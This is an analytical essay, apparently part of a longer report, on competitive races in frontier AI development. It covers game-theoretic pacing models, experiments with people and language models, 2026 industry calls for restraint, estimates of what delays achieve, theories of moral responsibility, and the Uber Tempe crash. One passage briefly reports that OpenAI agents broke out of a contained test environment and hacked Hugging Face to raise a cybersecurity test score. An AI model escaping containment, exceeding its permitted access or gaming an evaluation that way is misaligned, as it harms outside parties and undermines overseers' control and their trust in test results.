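|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.05 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Between the two cutoffs | From 0.05 to 0.5α | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 0.5α | Pacing, but not racing whatever happens |

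The upper cutoff is the growth a leading firm gives up by slowing to the threshold's speed while its rival keeps racing. It depends only on α, because the rival's progress reduces the leader's profits whether or not the leader slows down. When the hazard is above this cutoff, a leader gains from slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

A hazard of 0.02 falls in the racing region. Both firms prefer racing to permanent pacing at this hazard, so they can't sustain pacing by threatening to race after any breach, and any case against the race has to rest on harm to other people. If the firms race for ten years, the chance of disaster is about 18 per cent. Racing instead of pacing gains the two firms a combined 3.33 times one firm's yearly profit. If a disaster would cost everyone else more than about 37 times one firm's yearly profit, their expected loss exceeds the firms' gain.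 This calculation discounts the public's losses at the firms' own rate and leaves out any benefit to the public from faster progress.

At a hazard of 0.08, the outcome also depends on α. If α is 0.12 and β is 0.02, the upper cutoff is 0.06, so the firms are in the pacing region. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the upper cutoff is 0.1, and both racing and pacing are possible. Racing is then a trap, or a bad equilibrium, because each firm gets 5.56 when both could have had 6.67. If a firm that is level with a racing rival slowed down, it would lose profits and leave the hazard unchanged, because the rival would still push the frontier forward. In this model, profit-seeking firms have less reason to restrain themselves when the danger is moderate than when it is severe.

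Firms give up less by pacing when safety research is faster. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, pacing is worth 9.09, which beats racing even at a hazard of 0.02. Whether firms pace also depends on where they start. If the safety threshold is far behind, the leader never stops racing, because by waiting it would lose too much growth and still be exposed to the hazard.

Secrecy weakens restraint more when it lasts longer. Suppose a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a new model, some time after building it. By then, a rival that has raced in secret will have a lasting lead. With α at 0.2, β at 0.1 and a hazard of 0.08, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that the firms can sustain pacing if this delay is at most about 5.6 years. At a hazard of 0.06, the limit is 1.4 years.

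We can't infer from a model of two firms whether five could restrain themselves, since one firm that kept racing could advance the frontier alone. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, so in their model a firm can't speed it up by moving researchers from capability to safety. And we can't place today's companies in one of the three regions without knowing the hazard, which nobody can measure reliably.

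Greater danger can also speed up a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region", the conditions under which players deploy AGI as early as possible even though they expect a net loss from doing so, and finds that this region grows as the catastrophic risk increases. In that model the winner takes almost everything and the follower faces certain doom, so even a slim chance of surviving as the winner is better than waiting. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that waits can still do well, because its rival also wants to avoid a disaster. Whether fear of catastrophe slows a race therefore depends on what each side expects to happen if it comes second.

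### How much of the pressure comes from the prize?

Companies may race because they want to beat their rivals, or because they ignore part of the danger they create for others. Gan (2026) tries to separate these two causes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three companies each decide how much computing power to use to make AI more capable. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any company destroys what all three have at stake. If there is no catastrophe, one company wins a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a company's odds of winning.

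Going slower gives safety researchers more time, and Gan calculates how much a month's delay must reduce the total hazard before a lab will accept it. Under a rule that sets the same pace for every lab, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough to make up for receiving the profits a month later. A lab that decides alone counts only a third of the hazard it creates, so it requires three times as much, 0.0075. The delay would also worsen its odds of winning the prize, which adds another 0.075 to the reduction it requires. In total, the hazard must fall by about 0.083 before the lab will accept the delay, 33 times as much as under the shared rule.

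Gan then removes each force to see how the risk changes:

| Situation | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| The three labs race | 75% |
| Speed no longer affects who wins the prize | 12% |
| Labs compete for the prize, but each counts all the hazard it creates | 33% |
| A common rule sets the pace | 6% |

Removing the contest for the prize first closes 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule. But if each lab first takes into account all the hazard it creates, the risk falls from 75 to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then closes only the remaining 27 points. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65 per cent of the gap, or 44 per cent if the race starts with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75.

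These percentages describe a scenario and do not measure the real industry. The 75 per cent risk comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The calculation does show that, in this scenario, discounting and neglected hazard alone are too weak to explain such a fast race.

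In Gan's model, if one lab slows on its own to the pace the common rule would set, its rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That reduction is about 27 per cent of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. This is an intermediate result on the single-actor test, because one lab can reduce the risk but most of it remains. If the prize were smaller, rivals might respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

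Engineering improvements also lose some of their effect because labs respond by racing faster. If every lab raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 per cent. It would be 4 per cent if the labs used the same share for safety but kept to a common pace.

More surprisingly, the labs slow to the common pace if each immediately publishes its discoveries about capability. No lab can then get ahead, so moving faster no longer helps it win the prize. Each lab's research also advances all the others, so each lab takes the whole hazard into account. Gan notes that, in practice, labs publish findings late and keep some private. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use whatever the labs published.

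### What people did in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and paired them. Each person ran an imaginary company. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs, because many of the others failed a comprehension test, ran out of time or lost their partner.

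In each round, both players chose between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Safe paid 1 unit if the opponent also chose Safe and 0.6 if the opponent chose Unsafe, while Unsafe paid 2.4 against Safe and 2 against Unsafe. After the fifth round, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and players who were level shared them. But the winner, unlike the loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was proportional to how often the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

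Suppose the race lasts nine rounds, its expected length. Two players who always choose Safe get 59 units each. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect about 61 units when the maximum risk is 10 per cent, 27 when it is 60, and 7 when it is 90. Always choosing Unsafe therefore leaves both players worse off only at the two higher risk levels. But even at 90 per cent, a player who chooses Unsafe just once against an opponent who always chooses Safe wins the whole prize, and can expect about 99 units.

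Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also expected people's attitude to risk, measured with a separate gambling task, to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The finding in the title comes from later, exploratory analyses, so it needs confirmation in a new experiment.

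The clearest pattern in those analyses was that players copied their opponents. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were more than twice as high if the opponent had just done so. The evidence that players chose Unsafe more often when they were behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly a third higher for each step they were behind. This result was barely statistically significant, and it lost significance when the analysis left out first-round choices. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimate was in the opposite direction, with players who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

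Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether rivalry made people less careful. Testing that would require some participants to develop the same technology alone. A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas the danger is shared in the models by Fudenberg and Koh and by Gan. Students or Prolific recruits playing a short online game also don't answer to investors, employees or regulators as the head of an AI company does.

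### The same race with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the two-player game. Over the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56 per cent of the time, while the models' rates ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. All of them faced the same incentives, so the incentives alone do not explain these choices.

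The models also differed in how they responded to falling behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 per cent of the time when it was last and 20 per cent when it was leading. GPT-5.4-nano chose it about 85 per cent of the time in any position. When the prompt described GPT-5-nano's imaginary executive as fond of risk, it instead chose Unsafe more often when it was leading. Pham and colleagues suggest this may be because choosing Unsafe puts a player in the lead, so the leaders include more players who were already inclined to choose it. The same problem makes it hard to isolate the effect of race position in the human data.

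A language model may also choose Unsafe because it has lost track of the game. Pham and colleagues tested how well Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven, understood the game. It correctly answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules, but only 22 per cent of those that required updating the state of the race and 17 per cent of those about expected payoffs. The stronger models may understand the game better, but we cannot tell from their choices alone.

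Fernández Domingos and Han had interpreted their experiment using a model in which strategies spread when they earn more, and Pham and colleagues also reconstructed that model. At its main setting, it predicts that players choose Unsafe 98 per cent of the time when the maximum risk is 60 per cent, but only 2 per cent of the time when it is 90 per cent. The people in the experiment chose Unsafe about equally often at both levels. Fudenberg and Koh's cutoffs are just as sharp, and real firms may not respond to them any more precisely than these people responded to the change in risk.

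## Does restraint by one developer reduce the risk?

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI might soon speed up AI research beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that each company and each country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, a situation much like the one in the models of AI races. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to slow everyone down together.

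That summer, a swarm of OpenAI agents broke out of a contained test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. So a company can pause without waiting for its rivals, but this example doesn't show how much that achieves.

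### What the rivals said about their incentives

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom. He argued that building AI too fast was reckless, but that not building it would give up its benefits or leave it to authoritarian states. He proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, with roughly the same access as employees, to check whether the companies kept their safety commitments. Anthropic immediately committed to doing this. Amodei also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the speed of progress, and governments to seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states.

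Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, recounts in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed within a day of the essay's publication. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use, had dissented two days before the essay appeared, according to *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Martin thinks the companies see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Both were also preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the week of the calls for restraint. Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale.

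Martin's description also fits the assurance problem. If that is the problem the companies face, outside evaluators might be enough to keep both to a slower pace, without anyone changing their payoffs. The companies' public statements suggest that it is, but the statements are weak evidence, because a company that meant to race regardless could also promise to slow down if others did.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and telling investors about a $30 trillion market. A rule that slowed every company equally would also tend to preserve the leader's position. Amodei may be sincere and still benefit, which is one reason Karpf doesn't want AI companies to regulate themselves.

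The law also affects developers' incentives. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Competition law, for example, restricts agreements in which rivals limit what they produce. A developer can slow down alone without such an agreement, so the law makes joint restraint legally riskier than separate restraint, even if joint restraint would achieve more. In North's terms, competition law is one of the rules of the game, and a government could change it by exempting safety agreements.

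### What a six-week delay achieves

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Amodei might extend the delay if safety and security had not improved enough by January.

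The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, was less optimistic. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the group's modelling puts the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities at a median of only 2 to 3 days, or 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks.

The group's forecasting model uses "effective compute", a measure that treats better algorithms as extra computing power. The forecasters estimate how much of it an AI system would need to reach certain milestones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines one milestone as the point at which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. To estimate where that milestone falls, the forecasters measure how much AI already speeds up engineers and extrapolate the trend. Better AI also speeds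 up the research that produces the next AI. The effect of a delay is the difference between when dangerous capabilities arrive with it and when they arrive without it.

The estimate is small mainly because it assumes that Anthropic's research and development continue during the delay. Researchers can keep improving algorithms with help from existing models, so the postponed training run can start with better methods. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

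In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's model to study another of Amodei's proposals, that a company wait before using each new AI model for its own AI research. They also find modest effects, because researchers can meanwhile use the best model already in service, which is only slightly less capable. Larsen and Dean (2026) find a much larger effect in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, which proposes limiting the share of its computing power that a company may spend on making AI more capable. In their example, a company cuts that share from 64 to 19 per cent and uses most of the freed computing power to serve customers.

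| Measure | What it would postpone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One training run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days (Lifland) |
| A 14-day wait after every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks (Lifland) |
| A 14-day wait after every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| A 60-day wait after every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) |
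| A 15 per cent cap on computing power for capability research, from January 2027 | A rapid, self-reinforcing acceleration of AI progress | About a year (Larsen and Dean) |

The milestones differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. But waiting after every model slows each round of the process in which one model helps build the next, while postponing a single training run leaves most of that process unaffected. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment.

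Besides delaying dangerous capabilities, Anthropic wanted to use the six weeks to improve its next model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If it succeeds, the model is less likely to be stolen or to cause harm, so one company can reduce that part of the risk whatever its rivals do. The estimate of 2 to 3 days concerns only how soon dangerous capabilities arrive, and the benefit of postponing them depends much more on other companies.

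### The leader can give away only its lead

Lifland's summary of the six-week estimate does not specify whether or how rivals would respond, which affects how much time a delay gains. Suppose Anthropic would build a dangerous system on 1 June and its nearest rival would do so on 1 August. If Anthropic takes a month longer and the rival carries on as before, the world gains a month. If Anthropic stops for good, the world gains only two months, because the rival still finishes on 1 August. If the rival was ahead all along, Anthropic's delay gains no time.

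A company that slows down alone can delay the danger by no more than its lead over its competitors, unless it changes what they do. Among American companies, that lead is a few months at most, according to Amodei.

The US government could impose a slowdown on all American developers. According to Parekh, it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June. A slowdown could last only as long as the American lead over China, which Amodei says is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an international agreement. The AI Futures Project wants American developers to pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating an agreement.

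This arithmetic assumes that each developer progresses independently. Amodei suggests otherwise in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), conceding that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If followers depend on the leader for some of their progress, a slower leader also slows them, and can therefore delay the danger by more than the length of its lead.

### Would the others follow?

Amodei expects one company's conduct to influence the rest, and calls this a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. This is a plausible way for one company to change the incentives of others, but the evidence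 is Amodei's own recollection, and his strategy depends on the effect being real. It is also easier for a rival to copy a practice that attracts good staff than to match a delay that would lose it market position.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think that such limits would help but that developers could game them. Pachocki's proposal indicates that OpenAI wants restraint to be mutual, but it is not evidence that OpenAI would copy a rival's delay.

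Irving (2026) suggests in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a company could limit its losses from pausing first by stopping its capability research, moving the staff to alignment and products, and resuming if the others didn't follow. Suppose the company gains 3 from a joint pause and loses 1 from a short pause that nobody joins. Pausing first is then worthwhile if the chance that others will follow is above 25 per cent. If the company had to stay paused whatever happened, and would lose 12 if nobody joined, the chance would have to be above 80 per cent. As Irving recognises, this plan is difficult because the company must decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals are following, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

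Irving was replying to the blogger Scott Alexander, who opposes what he calls SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Alexander argues, in the summary Mowshowitz (2026) gives in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, that a global pause would be best but probably won't happen. The world may then depend on companies that take safety seriously, and persuading them to stop would leave the race to the others. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that Alexander's position is in practice the same plan as openly nationalist calls to race. In both, people conclude that powerful AI is dangerous, that they are the good guys, and that they should therefore build it first. If every developer reasons this way, they all keep racing because each trusts its own good intentions.

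Mowshowitz titles one part of his reply "It's Not the Incentives, It's You". This view gets some support from the events of 2026, when OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic postponed a training run. The pressure therefore left both companies some choice, though this doesn't settle whether it excuses what they do with that choice.

### Is the race in anyone's interest?

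In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing does not serve the racers' own interests. They argue that a race would raise the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and make safety research less likely to succeed. Winning may also be worth less than supporters of racing think, since the winner might not be able to dominate the losers. They think international cooperation, perhaps backed by deterrence, could secure most of the benefits at much lower risk. If they are right, the supposed dilemma rests partly on an overestimate of what winning is worth.

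*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) offers a more specific reason to think that the United States overestimates how much it would lose by slowing down. Parrack thinks the country's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than a research lead of a few months. As AI does more of the research, a country with more computing power can run more AI researchers and experiments, so it could give up some months of that lead and still be stronger. Parrack considers how this might fail, for example if American controls on chip exports broke down.

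Part of the argument against racing, that everyone would be better off cooperating, is also true in a prisoner's dilemma. To show that racing is a mistake, a critic must show that a developer does better by holding back even while its rivals race. The claims that the prize is smaller and the danger larger could help show this, because in the original Safe/Fast game, where each Fast firm adds its own hazard, they mean that k is lower and h higher than the players believe. If h exceeds k in that game, each firm does better by choosing Safe whatever the other does. But nobody can measure the hazard reliably, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whether holding back is better depends on it. A company may also gain from a race that harms its country, since most of the damage would fall on other people.

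Correcting one side's mistake may not be enough either. In the assurance version of the game, one Fast firm is as dangerous as two, so a firm that fully understands the danger still earns more by being Fast if it expects its rival to be Fast. It would need evidence that the rival had changed its mind too, which is one reason Amodei's plan starts with evaluators who can report from inside each company.

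## Who is answerable when harm has no single author?

Pressure from rivals can explain why a company took a risk without excusing it. Discussions of structural risk often blur this point, because "no culpable actor" can describe four different situations:

- Nobody is at fault. The service whose accurate harvest forecast led to hoarding may be an example, if its managers could not have foreseen the hoarding.
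- Many people are slightly at fault. Thousands of website owners publish machine-written articles to sell advertising, and together they make readers distrust genuine reports.
- A group is at fault, although none of its members is. A committee can approve something dangerous even though every member voted honestly and carefully.
- Someone is at fault but acted under pressure. A manager skips a test because a competitor is about to release its product.

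If nobody is at fault, punishing anyone would be unfair. Punishing one website owner out of thousands would also achieve very little. A fine makes more sense if an organisation is itself at fault. If a manager gave in to pressure, a regulator has reason both to hold the manager to account and to reduce the pressure.

### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for them. Thompson preferred to ask whether each official contributed to the outcome knowingly and freely. He rejected blaming whoever is in charge, because that person may have had little influence. He also rejected blaming the whole organisation, because that treats an official who objected like one who pushed the policy through.

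Thompson also examined officials' excuses, such as that somebody else would have done the same thing. This excuse resembles the single-actor test, but Thompson did not think it clears an official, since it implies only that a replacement would have been responsible too. The single-actor test can therefore help a government decide where to intervene, but it can't establish that anyone is blameless.

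The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s after failures by many people. She named three other obstacles to accountability: people accept software bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their products while refusing liability. One of her remedies was strict liability, under which a producer must pay for the harm its product causes whether or not it was careless. Victims can then claim compensation from the producer, and the producer has a reason to be careful, even if nobody can identify a culprit.

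Ibo van de Poel and colleagues gave a stricter definition in *The Problem of Many Hands* (2012), which uses climate change as its example. The problem arises when we can reasonably hold a group responsible for an outcome but not any of its individual members. Thompson's officials, by contrast, may each deserve some blame.

Slight faults can combine into a great danger. Suppose that a car has five independent safeguards, each run by a different team, and that it will hit someone only if all five fail. If each safeguard fails 10 per cent of the time, all five fail together once in 100,000 dangerous moments. If every team becomes a little careless and its failure rate doubles to 20 per cent, all five fail together 32 times as often. This is a problem for Thompson's approach, because assigning each team a little blame seems inadequate to the harm. One answer is that somebody should have been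 checking all five safeguards together, and that failing to do so was a serious fault.

### Machines that nobody can predict

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. We normally hold a manufacturer or operator responsible for a machine because they control it and can predict what it will do. A learning machine changes its behaviour through experience, so nobody may be able to predict or fully control it. Matthias thought it would then be unfair to blame the manufacturer or the operator. Society would have to either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

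But somebody chose to put the unpredictable machine to work. A developer who knows that a system makes one dangerous mistake in 10,000 trips can expect about ten in 100,000 trips, without knowing when they will happen. David Krueger similarly writes in *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* that failing to predict the particular way a system fails is no excuse. Matthias's argument is stronger if the developer can't even estimate how often the system will fail. Even then, we can ask whether more testing would have produced an estimate, and whether the developer should have waited for it.

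Daniel Tigard denies that the gap exists, arguing in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that our ordinary ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to deal with AI. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four gaps in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021). There may be nobody we can fairly blame, nobody who can explain what happened, no official who can answer to the public for it, or nobody who feels obliged to prevent the next failure. Closing one gap may leave the others open. Strict liability, for example, could compensate a victim's family without giving them an explanation.

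### When a group decides what none of its members would

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organised group can be an agent in its own right, with judgements that differ from those of its members. Suppose a panel of three must decide whether a self-driving car is ready for public roads. The car is ready only if its software, brakes and safety driver are all reliable.

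| | Software reliable? | Brakes reliable? | Driver reliable? | Car ready? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Member B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the panel votes on each part and then applies the rule, it approves the car, even though every member thinks the car isn't ready. The members would reject the car if they voted directly on whether it was ready. If the approved car then kills someone, each member can truthfully say that they answered every question honestly and thought the car was unsafe.

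List and Pettit argue that we can hold a group responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options and controls what it does. They worry that if we blamed only individuals, we would sometimes have nobody to blame for a serious wrong, and people could organise themselves to escape blame.

One objection is that all three members in the example could see the result and could have protested, and that somebody chose the voting procedure. List and Pettit accept that individuals can be responsible alongside the group, but then cases where no member is at fault may be rare. Punishing a group is also awkward, because a fine falls partly on shareholders and employees who had nothing to do with the decision.

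### Responsibility without blame

Iris Marion Young, a political philosopher, was more concerned with who should change a harmful structure than with who deserved blame for it. *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) describes Sandy, a fictional single mother who can't find an affordable flat near her work. The people she deals with treat her decently and obey the law, yet she may end up homeless. Young calls this a structural injustice because the combined actions of many people following accepted rules expose others to serious deprivation.

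Young thought everyone who takes part in such a process shares a responsibility to change it by acting with others. This responsibility is forward-looking and does not imply guilt. How much each person should do depends on their power over the process, how much they benefit from it, their interest in changing it and their ability to organise with others. If AI companies were neglecting safety to compete with each other, the head of a company would have to do more than a junior engineer, but even customers might have to do something. Young meant this responsibility to supplement ordinary blame, which she kept for people who had done something wrong.

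Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the book's foreword, doubts that we can separate the two kinds of responsibility neatly. If someone ought to help change a structure this year and does nothing, by next year they have failed in a duty, and it seems fair to blame them. By the same reasoning, a company that complains for years about a dangerous race but never tries to change its rules eventually deserves blame.

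### What happened in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with a safety driver at the wheel. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that the car detected Herzberg early enough for its emergency brakes to prevent the crash, but that engineers under competitive and career pressure had switched those brakes off. When they wrote, investigators had published only preliminary findings. Citing those findings, the Californian broadcaster KQED reported that the car had detected her about six seconds before hitting her and did not slow down because its built-in emergency braking was off.

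The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its final report nine months after the essay. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives a more complicated account.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it expected or did |
|---|---|---|
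| 5.6 | Vehicle | Did not place her in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Assumed she was stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Assumed she was stationary, then that she was driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and unknown object | Switched between the same two predictions |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Assumed she was stationary, then that she was riding along the next lane |
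| 1.5 | Unknown object | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Recognised an emergency and held back from braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gently |

The sensors detected Herzberg early, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote, but the software recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before the crash. Each time the software reclassified her, it ignored her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to expect them.

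Uber had restricted two separate braking systems. Its own software did not brake or warn the driver for one second after detecting an emergency. Uber said this delay was meant to avoid extreme manoeuvres after false alarms. If the hardest braking Uber allowed could still prevent the crash altogether after that second, the software applied it. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently.

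The pause probably made little difference that night. Uber limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it build up by only 5 metres per second squared each second. The brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach that limit, and only 1.2 seconds remained. A rough calculation suggests that braking at once within these limits would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 miles per hour to the mid-thirties.

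Volvo's emergency braking system might have saved Herzberg. Volvo simulated 20 versions of her movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. But Volvo's system switched off whenever Uber's was driving. Both companies said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

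### How strong is the evidence of pressure?

The NTSB does not mention any competitive motive for restricting the brakes. The claims about dangerous trade-offs and a new chief executive appear in a November 2018 Business Insider investigation, based on interviews with seven current and former employees and on internal documents. According to these sources, managers feared that the chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, would close the unit, and they planned to impress him with a smooth demonstration ride. One document set a limit of one "bad experience" per ride for a public demonstration at the end of the year.

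Two days after that document went out, engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard. They cited safety, saying a sudden manoeuvre could endanger other drivers who weren't paying attention. One employee pointed out that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother. Business Insider said only that the decision "may have been motivated, at least in part," by a wish to please the boss. Zwetsloot and Dafoe said the engineers acted out of competitive fear, which is more than this evidence supports.

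Another Uber decision shows the link between commercial aims and weaker safeguards more clearly. Until the autumn of 2017, two people rode in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record what the software did. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, and told the NTSB this allowed it to run more test cars. Former employees also complained about bonuses for reaching milestones quickly, though Uber said only a few people had received them. Uber admitted in its own safety report that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". One was how far a car drove without human help, which could make a driver reluctant to take over.

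Uber's oversight was weak too. The unit had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 drivers breaking its ban on mobile phones and dismissed nine of them. Arizona let developers test cars with a driver inside without applying for permission. The federal road safety agency asked developers for voluntary safety reports but published no evaluation of them.

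### Who was at fault?

The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and prevent the crash, so it named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did among the contributing factors. The NTSB's rules do not allow it to assign blame, so naming a probable cause is not a verdict.

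In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part (Fortune, 2019). The company had already settled with Herzberg's family. According to the law firm Jones Day (2019), the prosecutor's office gave no further explanation, so we can't tell whether it thought Uber had done nothing criminal or only that it could not prove a crime by a company.

Vasquez originally faced a charge of negligent homicide, according to the local television station ABC15. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). The criminal case ended with the last person in the causal chain, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe would have expected. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this role a "moral crumple zone", because a human operator can absorb the blame for a system they only partly control, just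 as part of a car's body absorbs the force of a collision.

Vasquez had enough control to prevent the crash, but Uber had made distraction more likely. She had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode, and people are bad at watching for rare failures in a machine that usually works. Uber had also removed the colleague who might have noticed her using her phone.

With so many failures, we can rule out that nobody was at fault. The problem of many hands describes the crash better, but several of the faults were not slight. Some evidence also suggests that the group was at fault and its members were not. One engineer told Business Insider that teams often did not know which features other teams had disabled. Khosrowshahi admitted to staff that "we have screwed up", according to Business Insider's *We have screwed up*. But Uber's managers could have appointed a safety manager, checked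 the recordings or kept two people in each car.

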